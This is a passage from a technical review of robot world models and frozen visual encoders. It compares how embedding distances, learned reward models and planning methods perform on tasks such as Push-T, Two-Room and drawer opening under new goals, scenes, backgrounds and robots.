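The study is small. It used one type of model with 15 million parameters, three simulated tasks and 50 test trajectories, with three training runs and three planning seeds. On the cube task, the same model's success rate ranged from 58% to 84% across seeds. Fifteen versions are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. LeWorldModel's encoder was not frozen during training, and success was measured with replanning, which can hide differences in prediction. The results are good evidence against choosing a model by one-step error alone, but they do not measure how much accuracy matters for DINO-WM.

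*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) found that the relationship between prediction error and success depended on how far away the goal was. It compared three versions of LeWorldModel in Two-Room, with one-step errors of 0.83, 0.41 and 0.12 times the error of predicting no movement. For goals 25 steps away, success rose from 78% to 84% to 94% as prediction improved. For more distant goals, under a particular step limit, the success rates were 54%, 12% and 20%, in the same order.

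Alrasheed and colleagues' tests with frozen encoders support the same conclusion. The much larger predictor was more accurate but did not extend the reliable range.

One reason is that planning depends on differences between candidates. Suppose the goal is at position 10, and two action sequences really end at 8.0 and 8.4. Model A predicts 8.5 and 8.9, so both predictions are off by 0.5, but it picks the right sequence. Model B predicts 8.3 and 8.2. Its mean squared error is about a quarter of A's, yet it picks the wrong one. (A large enough shared error can still do harm. If a model adds 2 to both endings, it predicts 10.0 and 10.4 and also picks the wrong sequence.)

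Min and colleagues looked for this effect in four world models on four tasks. They split each model's error into a part shared by all candidates and a part that differed between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 model-task combinations. They then used the real outcomes to correct one part at a time. In six combinations, correcting only the part that differed led to better choices than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error.

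Four of those six combinations used frozen DINOv2 features. Correcting the shared part was not clearly better in any of the 16, but it worked better in a separate test with LeWorldModel on Push-T and Reacher. Which correction is more useful therefore depends on the model and the task, and can't be determined from the total prediction error.

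## Do frozen goal spaces carry over to new tasks, scenes and robots?

The main appeal of a frozen encoder is that one network should work everywhere, but most of the DINO-WM tests so far used the same walls, blocks and backgrounds as the training data. Whether a goal space carries over depends on what changes, because the encoder, the distance between embeddings or, if the robot plans, the learned predictor can fail.

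| What changes | Example | What has to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A familiar block has to go to a new place | The distance, which has to rank outcomes around a new point |
| Layout or object | The door has moved, or the block has another shape | Mainly the predictor; without one, the encoder and the distance |
| Appearance | The background has another colour, or something hides the block | The encoder first, since its errors also affect the distance and the predictor |
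| Robot | A different arm does the task | The encoder and the distance, and a predictor that fits the new arm's commands |

### A new goal in a familiar scene

A new goal requires no training, because the robot only has to encode another photograph and measure distances to the resulting point. The main DINO-WM tests by Zhou and colleagues used new goals, so their results show how well it handles them. In the particle task, for example, every training trajectory started from the same arrangement of particles. The tests started from other arrangements, and the target was a square of random size in a random place.

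TD-MPC2, an older world model, normally uses a task's rewards to shape its embeddings, which is a risk when rewards are missing. When Zhou and colleagues trained it without rewards, it reached none of the goals in Maze, Wall, Reach or Push-T. That is a harsh test of TD-MPC2, but a robot given a new goal photograph usually has no recorded rewards for that goal either.

Some goals are hard even in familiar scenes. The failures described earlier, with distant goals and goals behind walls, all happened in scenes like those in the training data.

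### New walls, new shapes and fewer particles

Zhou and colleagues also tested DINO-WM in three kinds of unfamiliar scene. In the first, they trained a predictor on 10,240 random trajectories with many wall and door positions, then tested it on positions not in the training data. In the second, they trained on four block shapes and tested on two others. The six shapes included Tetris-like blocks and a plus sign. In the third, they reused the particle model without retraining, but with fewer than half as many particles.

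The first two columns show success rates, and the last shows Chamfer distance, where lower is better. The methods in the first four rows use frozen encoders. DreamerV3 and IRIS, both older world models, learn their own.

| Encoder or model | New walls | New shapes | Fewer particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, patch features | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| DINOv2, global embedding | 0.64 | 0.18 | 1.36 |
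| R3M | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.12 |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 1.53 |
| IRIS | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

DINOv2's patch features did best in every column, but the wall results are weak evidence for frozen encoders in general. DreamerV3, which learned its encoder from the task's own images, came close on the wall task. If each success rate comes from 50 trials, as in the main tests, the two differ by only three successes. Training on many layouts may have mattered as much as the choice of encoder.

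Even the best model failed about two times in three with new shapes. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the training data, saying that a predictor trained on only four shapes can't easily infer the physical properties of a fifth. This is plausible, because how far a push turns a block depends on where the pusher touches it and how its mass is spread. DINOv2 was trained on millions of photographs and may well represent the outline of a plus sign, but those photographs don't show how the plus sign turns when pushed.

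Compared with ordinary Push-T, the success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.34 with patch features, from 0.44 to 0.18 with the global embedding and from 0.42 to 0.16 with R3M. All three kept about 40% of their original success rate, which is consistent with a cause outside the encoder.

However, the training data also differed. The ordinary Push-T predictor learned from expert demonstrations replayed with noise, while the predictor for new shapes learned from random movements, which probably include fewer useful pushes. Testing the predictor for new shapes on its four training shapes would show how much of the drop came from the new shapes, but the paper reports no such test. The distance may also have contributed to the drop. Zhang and Li found that it ranked DINO-WM's final candidates poorly even with the familiar T-shaped block and real images of the outcomes.

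Zhou and colleagues suggest that patch features helped with the particles because each small square of the image still held a familiar number of them, even though the whole image did not. The results for DINOv2's global embedding fit this idea: the Chamfer distance rose from 0.79 to 1.36 with the global embedding and from 0.26 to 0.63 with patch features. But R3M and the ImageNet ResNet also use one embedding for the whole image, and their results were already poor and worsened only slightly. The explanation remains a guess, given that the original particle task had ten test cases per model.

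### New backgrounds

Embedding distance to a goal image can still rank states correctly after the background changes. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the position of a ball and the colour of the floor. The goal photograph shows the ball at 10 and the floor at colour 0, but someone has since repainted the floor to colour 5. With the ball at 7, the distance to the goal is √(3² + 5²), or 5.83. With the ball at 9, it is √(1² + 5²), or 5.10, so a planner would still correctly prefer the ball at 9.

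A distance reward would be weaker, though. Moving the ball from 7 to 9 would earn 0.73 instead of 2, and the distance would never fall below 5. In a real encoder, the background can also change the ball's features, so a predictor trained on the old background then receives inputs unlike any in its training data.

Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, tested how visual changes to the scene affect DINO-WM with frozen DINOv2 features. They changed the background only at test time, or added coloured dots that moved through the maze without touching the ball. Each result comes from 50 start-goal pairs. They report each model's drop relative to its own score on the original background. These drops convert to the following success rates in the maze.

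| Test images | DINO-WM | DINO-WM trained with varied backgrounds | With JEPA-Bisim's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original background | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Slight change | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Colour gradient | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Large colour change | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Large colour gradient | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Moving dots | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

For the model in the middle column, Toso and colleagues recoloured the background in 40% of the training data. The encoder and the distance stayed the same, so only the predictor could change. Average success on the altered images rose from 0.63 to 0.76, so part of DINO-WM's weakness came from training its predictor on only one background.

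The last column adds a small trained network, which Toso and colleagues call a bisimulation encoder, between DINOv2 and the predictor. It reduces each patch feature from 384 numbers to 32. Let w and w′ be the filtered embeddings of two images, a and a′ the actions that follow, and T the predictor. Training pushes the filter towards

‖w − w′‖ = γ · ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖

where γ is below 1. Two situations should therefore be close together if the predictor expects similar things to happen next.

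This rule removes differences that never change. If two images differ only in the colour of the floor, by an amount c, they will still differ by c one step later. The rule requires c = γ · c, so c must be 0. But the same reasoning applies to two balls that stay equally far apart. A filter that gives every image the same embedding also satisfies the rule, so the representation can again collapse, which freezing had ruled out.

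Toso and colleagues add a term that keeps the filtered embeddings varied, except along the direction in which the DINOv2 features vary most. In the maze, that direction mostly captured background and layout. This exception may explain much of the filter's success, since the altered backgrounds appeared only in the tests and the filter could not have learned to ignore them by comparing them with the original during training.

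DINOv2 stays frozen, but the planner now measures distance between filtered embeddings. The filter is trained together with the predictor, so the goal space changes during world-model training.

The benefit was less clear on Push-T, where both models learned from only 1,000 samples. Across the five altered conditions, DINO-WM lost an average of 47.6% of its original success rate and the filtered model lost 7.8%. But the filter probably lowered success in the unaltered scene, where the filtered model's success rate was 0.36, compared with 0.48 for DINO-WM. It still helped when the scene changed, raising the average success rate from about 0.25 to 0.33.

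A weak model can also have a small relative loss. With SimDINOv2, a simplified version of DINOv2, the filtered model lost only 3% in the maze, but it had solved just 40% of the original tests. Plain DINO-WM still averaged 63% on the altered images. When Toso and colleagues trained the visual encoder from scratch along with the filter, the average loss was 29.4%, so the filter didn't provide robustness without pretrained features.

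### Hidden objects and blurred images

*PhiJEPA* (Yamada and Tsai, 2026) compares six frozen encoders in DINO-WM on Push-T. Five learned from about a million photographs in ImageNet, without using the labels. Of these, iBOT is a close relative of DINO. Simple I-JEPA, DSeq-JEPA and PhiJEPA learn, as I-JEPA does, by predicting the embeddings of hidden image regions. LeJEPA learns by matching different views of the same photograph. The sixth encoder is a larger DINOv2 than the one in the original DINO-WM.

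For each encoder, they trained a new predictor on the same schedule. They then covered the T-shaped block in the starting image with magenta squares, blurred the image, or did both, but left the goal image unchanged. The robot executed one plan without replanning. Each success rate comes from 150 episodes.

| Frozen encoder | Clean | Block covered | Moderate blur | Strong blur | Moderate blur, block covered |
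|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| iBOT | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| LeJEPA | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| DSeq-JEPA | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Simple I-JEPA | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| PhiJEPA | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Performance on clean images was a poor guide to performance under the other conditions. iBOT did best on clean images but worst with the block covered. LeJEPA almost matched iBOT on clean images but nearly always failed under strong blur. DINOv2 had the lowest score on clean images, but moderate blur did not measurably reduce it. PhiJEPA did well under moderate blur, probably because its pretraining included blur of that kind. Its success rate halved under strong blur, which exceeded any blur in its pretraining.

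Covering the block with magenta squares causes a problem before the planner measures any distance. The encoder turns the squares into patch features, so the predictor starts from a representation that doesn't match the real scene.

Yamada and Tsai repaired some of this without retraining anything. PhiJEPA's pretraining also produces a second network, normally discarded, that predicts the features of hidden patches. Using it to fill in the covered patches raised success from 0.33 to 0.59. Simple I-JEPA's own network raised its success from 0.33 to 0.63. When the rest of the image was also moderately blurred, PhiJEPA reached 0.65 and Simple I-JEPA only 0.25. Even copying the nearest visible patch raised PhiJEPA's success to 0.55 on unblurred images.

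These repairs require knowing which patches are covered, which is harder when the robot's own arm covers them than when the cover is an easily detected magenta. The predictors trained for 15 passes through the data, compared with 100 in the original DINO-WM work, so longer training might change the ranking of the encoders. All the results come from one simulated task, and moving obstacles or replanning could also change them.

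Neither study tested a change of camera, which also changes appearance. The earlier results on FrankaKitchen and the V-JEPA 2-AC robots suggest it matters, since both systems worked better from some viewpoints than others.

### A new robot

A learned predictor can't simply be reused on a different robot, because the same command can have different effects. A command of 0.1 might move one robot's gripper 10 cm forward and turn another robot's elbow by 0.1 radians. DINO-WM learns the effects of commands from recordings of the specific robot it will control. V-JEPA 2-AC worked in new laboratories without further training, but it used the same model of arm as in its training data, so this result shows transfer to new scenes, not to new robots.

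VIP's distance doesn't depend on commands, which is why an encoder trained on videos of human hands could provide rewards for a robot. But the goal images in the VIP tests showed the same robot that had to do the task. A harder test would use a goal image showing another arm, or a person's hand, at the end of the task. The distance would have to be unaffected by the difference between the arms, but Verghese and Atkeson's cloth experiment suggests that the arm can dominate VIP's distance. None of the VIP, LIV or DINO-WM results described here comes from a test that replaces the robot while keeping the scene and task the same.

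### VIP, LIV and R3M beside newer reward models

Newer reward models usually take a video and an instruction and estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained one such model and compared it with LIV. Two larger benchmarks followed, *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) and *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), but neither includes VIP, LIV or R3M in its main comparison. VIP does appear in the TimeRewarder comparison by Liu and colleagues and in Verghese and Atkeson's robot experiments.

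| Comparison | Older encoder tested | Tasks new to the reward model? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LIV | Yes | Scores for recorded videos |
| Lee and colleagues | None | Yes | Scores for recorded videos; success after training |
| Liang and colleagues | None | Yes | Ranking of recorded videos; success after training |
| Liu and colleagues | VIP | No | Success after training |
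| Verghese and Atkeson | VIP | Yes | Success after training |

Zhang and colleagues tested their reward model, ReWiND, on 17 simulated Meta-World tasks that looked like the training tasks but needed different movements, such as closing a door instead of opening it. They scored every video against every instruction, so a good model should give its highest scores where the two match. They also tested LIV, both as released and after further training on 100 demonstrations of 20 other tasks. ReWiND separated matching from mismatched pairs more clearly than either version. On the paper's measures of reward quality, it improved on the other models by 23% to 74%.

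ReWiND also uses a frozen encoder, DINOv2, so this result doesn't count against frozen encoders. It trains a small network on the DINOv2 embeddings to estimate progress from the sequence of frames and the instruction. Some of the training videos run forward and then backward, so that a robot appears to reach for a cup, grasp it and then lose it. The network learns to lower its estimate during the reversed part. LIV measures the distance between one image at a time and the goal, and has no such training.

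The choice of measure can hide a weakness in handling failures. Liang and colleagues use two measures. Value-order correlation checks whether the score rises steadily during a successful video, and is 1 if the score always rises with time. Kendall's τ checks whether the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts correctly. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. With three videos there are three pairs, so one pair in the wrong order gives (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Random ordering gives about 0.

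When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer only to predict progress in successful videos, it scored 0.93 on the first measure and 0.31 on the second. When they also trained it to compare pairs of videos, including failed attempts, the first score barely changed, at 0.94, but the second rose to 0.64. This supports the earlier doubt about whether VIP and LIV can recognise failure, which their falling distances on successful videos did not show.

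The test set had 976 videos from three institutions, showing six kinds of body, including human hands. Robometer's training data lacked three of the six. A version of ReWiND trained on the same million recordings as Robometer scored 0.51 for steady progress but only 0.01 for the order of attempts. ReWiND's success in Meta-World had not carried over to these scenes and robots. The comparison did not include LIV, which had lost to ReWiND in Meta-World but might not lose to it here, because the order of two models can change with the test.

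Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on grading 2,831 robot videos from 1 to 5, with instructions that were absent from RoboReward's training data. RoboReward-8B had the lowest average grading error, at 0.67 overall, but its average error was 1.39 on recordings from one two-armed robot. The groups of recordings also differ in their tasks and cameras, so the larger error can't be attributed to the robot alone.

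They then trained policies on a real arm for two tasks that were new to the reward model. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Reward used in training | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |

The model with the smaller grading error also trained the better policies. In an earlier simulation with three tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recordings and the success of policies trained with it. Accuracy on recordings is therefore useful, but an average can hide the errors that training amplifies. Liang and colleagues report that the smaller RoboReward-4B often gave its top grade when the robot picked up the wrong object. On their real arm, training with RoboReward-4B raised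 success from 20% to 55%, while training with Robometer reached 85%. Luo and colleagues found a similar weakness in Robometer when policies trained with it opened the wrong drawer.

Only one of the two comparisons that include VIP is relevant to transfer. Liu and colleagues trained the reward methods on expert videos of the test tasks, so VIP's poor results were on tasks that its training data covered. Verghese and Atkeson used VIP as released, so the drop in success they saw after practice is more direct evidence about new tasks. None of the five comparisons uses R3M as a reward.

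## What can be changed to make the distance more reliable, and at what cost?

In the two-drawer example, the embedding recorded whether the right drawer was open, but straight-line distance gave that number almost no weight. Developers can train a small network on top of the frozen encoder to correct the weighting, measure distance differently in the same embedding, or change the encoder. (The re-rendering repair changed the images and the round-trip check added a penalty for plans that disagree with their predictions, so either could accompany these remedies.)

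### Training a score on top of the frozen encoder

A network on top of the encoder can correct how much the drawer counts toward the distance, but it can't recover information the encoder discarded, such as which of the two mugs had moved.

Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, fitted such a network to hand-written rewards. It takes patch features from a small, frozen DINOv3 for two camera views, together with an embedding of the instruction, and returns one score. The training data came from 24 simulated tasks. It included random movements as well as expert ones, because a policy that has just started learning mostly visits situations an expert would avoid. For two images from the same task, training minimises

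log( 1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)/2) )

where s₁ is the score of the image with the higher hand-written reward. If s₁ is larger than s₂ by 4, the loss is 0.13. If it is smaller by 4, the loss is 2.13.

Like R3M's loss, this one trains the network on an order, but the order comes from the state of the task instead of the time in the video. In one recording, an expert policy moved away from a drawer before closing it, and the network's score fell during the detour. A reward learned from frame order would have encouraged the detour.

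The network usually ordered pairs of images correctly on new recordings of the training tasks. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 51%, about chance, on closing a drawer, a task outside its training data, although it had been trained on opening one. Krack and colleagues attribute the drop to the hand-written reward for closing the drawer, which stays at zero during most random movements. But their accuracy measure leaves out pairs with nearly equal rewards, so ties alone don't explain the drop. The ordering worsened less on expert recordings, where Kendall's τ fell from 0.94 to 0.72.

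They also trained policies with PPO on eight of the training tasks. The simulator gave a reward for completing the task, and the network's score s was used only in a shaping term, γ · s(next) − s(current), like the one inside the VIP reward. PPO solved a few tasks with the completion reward alone, but it solved most of them only with the shaping term or the full hand-written reward. It never solved the assembly task.

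As in the VIP reward, this term doesn't change which policy is best, even if the score is wrong. That guarantee weakens when the cameras don't capture everything that matters. Because shaping limits the harm from a bad score, the PPO test doesn't show what a policy would learn from the network's score alone.

This remedy requires a hand-written reward for every training task, which the goal photograph was meant to replace. It is useful only if the score carries over to tasks or robots that have no such reward. So far the evidence for that is the one held-out task and some example curves from a real arm picking up a cube, where Krack and colleagues had no true reward to compare with.

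Dream2Reward, which rewards the robot when frozen DINOv3 features change as they would in a successful attempt, needs only recordings of successes. Its model predicts the change from the last four frames and the instruction. Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind ReWiND) compare this predicted change v with the real change u:

score = cosine(u, v) · m − 0.3 · (1 − m)

where m is the length of the shorter change divided by the length of the longer one. A change that matches the prediction scores 1. A change in the right direction but twice as large scores 0.35, a reversal of the right size scores −1, and no change at all scores −0.3.

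Comparing changes doesn't correct the weights of the features. In the two-drawer embedding, success moves the scene from (0, 0) to (1, 0.1), and opening the wrong drawer moves it to (1, 0). These changes are so similar that opening the wrong drawer would score 0.99. DINOv3 may give objects more weight than this toy embedding does, and Zhang and colleagues found that successful clips scored lower when paired with the wrong instruction. But they did not report a test with the right action on the wrong object.

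On 400 recordings from a real arm, Dream2Reward gave a randomly chosen success a higher average score than a randomly chosen failure 95% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer. Both figures could largely reflect a difference between human demonstrations and policy attempts, because 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations and all 166 failures came from a policy. A score that ranked the human demonstrations highest and everything else at random would also reach about 93%. On a separate set of recordings from 40 tasks, Dream2Reward gave a below-neutral score to 74.5% of the steps in poorly rated attempts, compared with 41.3% for Robometer.

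Policy training provides stronger evidence. The policies that closed a drawer and a microwave with nearly perfect results in simulation learned from Dream2Reward's score alone. On a real robot arm, Zhang and colleagues used the score to label 100 recorded attempts for each of four tasks, then trained a network on the labels to guide an existing policy. The guided policy succeeded in 69 of 200 trials, compared with 34 without guidance and 56 with Robometer's labels. The gain over the unguided policy is clear, but the difference from Robometer could be due to chance.

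Mylonas and Spyropoulos let the robot collect the training data itself. They add a small adapter to frozen I-JEPA features, which the planner uses only to compare a predicted ending with the goal. At first the adapter changes nothing. It then learns in stages:

1. The planner tries to reach each training goal from nearby starting points, where the raw distance is usually reliable.
2. In a successful attempt, later images should usually be closer to the goal than earlier ones. For each such pair, the loss is max(0, margin + later distance − earlier distance), which is zero once the later image is closer by at least the margin.
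3. The planner uses the adapted distance to collect more attempts. After three rounds of collecting and fitting, it moves on to starting points farther from the goal.

With the adapter, success on new goals rose from 27 of 50 cases to 49 in the two-room environment, and from 41 of 50 to 48 in the U-shaped maze. The encoder, the world model and the planner's settings stayed the same. The adapter also improved the distances when the wall and doorway moved. For pairs of positions across the wall from the goal, it placed the one with the shorter route closer in 77.1% of cases, up from 48.5%. Mylonas and Spyropoulos did not test planning in those new layouts.

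This remedy needs many practice attempts and a signal for whether each one succeeded. The two-room adapter took 6,121 attempts, about three times the number of episodes recorded for the world model, although the ball has only two coordinates. The number of starting points needed grows quickly as a scene gains objects and joints. The tests used only a planner, so they don't show whether a policy trained on the adapted distance would find new false goals.

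### Measuring distance differently in the same embedding

The maze heatmaps from frozen encoders were often reliable near the goal and misleading farther away. You et al. found the same pattern in LeWorldModel, so they build long distances out of short ones. They encode 5,000 training images and link two of them if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. To score a predicted ending, they connect it and the goal to their nearest images and find the shortest chain of links between them. For endings very close to the goal, they still use the straight-line distance.

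Suppose a ball behind a wall is at a straight-line distance of 3 from the goal, and the chain through the doorway has links of length 2, 3, 2 and 2. The new distance is the sum of the links, 9. A planner that compares these chain distances no longer favors pressing the ball against the wall.

The table gives success rates in percent for the most distant goals tested, 75 steps away in Two-Room and 100 in the other tasks. The last two columns come from 100 episodes per task in which the planner ran every candidate in the simulator instead of predicting its outcome.

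| Task | Straight line | Graph | Straight line, real outcomes | Graph, real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 27.3 | 94.6 | 19 | 100 |
| Reacher | 80.6 | 100 | – | – |
| Cube | 34.8 | 50.6 | 38 | 74 |
| Push-T | 12.8 | 27.9 | 13 | 36 |

The graph also helped with real outcomes, so it was correcting the distance and not just compensating for bad predictions. Searching four times as many candidates improved the straight-line results by at most 3.2 points. You et al. also tested a version that kept the graph's images but measured straight-line distances between them. It gained 14 points in Two-Room, compared with 67 for the full method, so most of the benefit came from following the links.

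The graph needs no labels or further training, and it lengthens a search by at most 7%. But it can be fragile. With 2,500 images instead of 5,000, one link crossed the wall in Two-Room, and success on the most distant goals fell from 96% to 73%. Other links changed too, so this one may not be the only cause of the drop. The links also have no direction, so the graph can't represent a step that the robot can't undo. A gripper just short of a cube also looks much like one holding it, which may be why the cube task stayed difficult.

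In *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, Jang and Ryoo (2026) still use straight-line distance but compute it from fewer directions of the embedding. They fit a matrix A that predicts each embedding from the previous one, z′ ≈ A·z, and keep the directions in which the prediction leaves the least noise.

In a single direction, the prediction is z′ = λ·z + noise. LeWorldModel's training pushes the variance in every direction towards 1, so λ² plus the noise variance should be close to 1. A direction with λ = 0.99 has a noise variance of about 0.02 and stays in the distance calculation. A direction with λ = 0.3 has a noise variance of about 0.91 and is a good candidate for removal.

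This raised success from 60.0% to 96.7% in Two-Room and from 42.0% to 96.7% in a U-shaped maze when plans were twice as long as usual. Keeping the same number of random directions brought no comparable gain. But on Reacher and the cube task, the method did little better than random directions, and on Push-T it worked best when it kept all the directions. Predictable directions aren't necessarily relevant, since a background that never changes is also easy to predict.

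Jang and Ryoo also compared their distance with a trained network that estimates the number of steps from one embedding to another. The two were within two percentage points of each other on average across the tasks. The projection doesn't need step counts as labels, but it needs some test episodes with known outcomes to choose how many directions to keep.

Whether the projection helps depends on how the encoder was trained. Jang and Ryoo retrained LeWorldModel in Two-Room with several methods of preventing collapse. The projection improved success with all three methods that shape the distribution of the embeddings. With a fourth, which does not constrain the distribution, success stayed at 52%. Neither the graph nor the projection was tried on DINOv2 or VIP in these papers, and both were tested with planners, not with policies trained on the new distance.

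### Changing the encoder

Ma and colleagues improved LIV by training it further with its own loss on robot videos and their written descriptions, then froze it again for planning. In the simulated kitchen, this raised success from 1.3% to 20.0%. The extra training requires described videos from the robot's own setting, and the new distances need to be checked again. It also doesn't guarantee a good reward, since LIV still performed worse than ReWiND after it.

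LeWorldModel does without pretraining. Its encoder, a small vision transformer, starts from scratch and learns together with the predictor from recorded images and actions. Training minimises

‖ predicted embedding − embedding of the next image ‖² + 0.09 · R

The first term alone would favour collapse, because shrinking the embeddings lowers it. Shrinking them also raises the regulariser R, known as SIGReg, which measures how far the embeddings depart from a bell-curve distribution with variance 1 in every direction.

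R controls how widely the embeddings spread, but not what they encode. Jang and Ryoo argue that when a scene has only a few facts to encode, noise fills the remaining directions. In Chen and colleagues' test with random photographs, the embeddings mostly encoded the background.

Neither LeWorldModel nor DINO-WM was consistently better in comparisons between them. In Hu and colleagues' tests, LeWorldModel did better on Push-T and slightly better on Reacher and the cube, while DINO-WM did better in Two-Room and PointMaze. In Tian and colleagues' tests, DINO-WM did better on Push-T, although the two models may not have been tested on identical goals.

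These results don't isolate the effect of freezing, because LeWorldModel represents an image with 192 numbers and DINO-WM with 75,264, and their predictors also differ. A cleaner test would start two otherwise identical models from DINOv2 and freeze the encoder in only one.

The smaller embedding makes LeWorldModel much faster. In tests by You and colleagues, a search through 9,000 sequences took about half a second on one graphics card. Zhou and colleagues timed a DINO-WM search through 1,000 sequences at 53 seconds, though probably on different hardware.

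Training the encoder on the task doesn't solve the problem of distant goals. The LeWorldModel paper reports 96% success on Push-T for goals 25 steps away. You et al. measured 89% with the released model under the same protocol, but only 12% in their own tests with goals 100 steps away.

### When can training change the reward again?

A network on top of a frozen encoder has its own parameters, but if they stay fixed while the policy learns, the encoder and the network together act as one larger frozen function. Rewarding DINO and Dream2Reward both work this way. Zhang and colleagues also fixed the scaling of Dream2Reward's scores before training began.

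The graph, the projection, LeWorldModel's encoder and the further-trained LIV are also fixed before planning starts. LeWorldModel's encoder and JEPA-Bisim's filter change during world-model training, so both need protection against collapse.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos refit their adapter after every round, using attempts it helped to guide. An outside signal determines which attempts succeeded. The adapter can't reach zero loss by giving every image the same distance, because each pair would still have a loss equal to the margin. The method is weakest on failed attempts, because it ranks their images by how close the current adapter places them to successful routes. If the adapter wrongly places a spot behind the wall near a successful route, the next round of fitting can reinforce that mistake.

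Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose a reward that seems to invite this problem, because it comes from the visual encoder of the robot's own policy. The policy is a version of OpenVLA, a large model that turns images and instructions into actions. It learned from 245 demonstrations to put a small cube into a container. The core of the proposed reward for a new attempt is

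e^(−d/τ)

where d is the average squared distance from the embedding of the final image to those of the most similar successful endings in the demonstrations. An attempt with d = 0 earns 1, and one with d = τ earns 0.37.

Schaffer and colleagues freeze the encoder after imitation learning, before trial-and-error learning begins. They also freeze the original policy and train only a second, smaller controller to correct its movements. They may later train the whole policy, but they would still compute the reward with a saved copy of the old encoder. In both versions, trial-and-error learning can't change the reward by changing the encoder.

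If they used the changing encoder instead, the problem would return. Because they scale every embedding to length 1, shrinking the embeddings would have no effect, but the encoder could still map every final image to the same point, which would give every attempt a reward of 1. Preventing this would take a separate training signal, like the decoy task in DISCERN. A saved copy is simpler, but once the policy's encoder changes, the robot has to run both encoders, which loses some of the computing time the proposal was meant to save.

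The set of successful examples has to stay fixed too. Suppose a robot added to the set every attempt that ended within distance 1 of an existing example. An attempt at distance 0.9 from the original would join, then one at 1.8, then one at 2.7. The standard for success would drift even though the encoder never changed. Schaffer and colleagues avoid this by taking their examples only from the original demonstrations.

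The proposal still has to be tested as a reward. The robot currently succeeds in 28 of 50 trials using imitation alone. The planned tests include attempts in which the robot puts the wrong object in the container or leaves the object hanging above it. In these cases, the final image may look much like a success.
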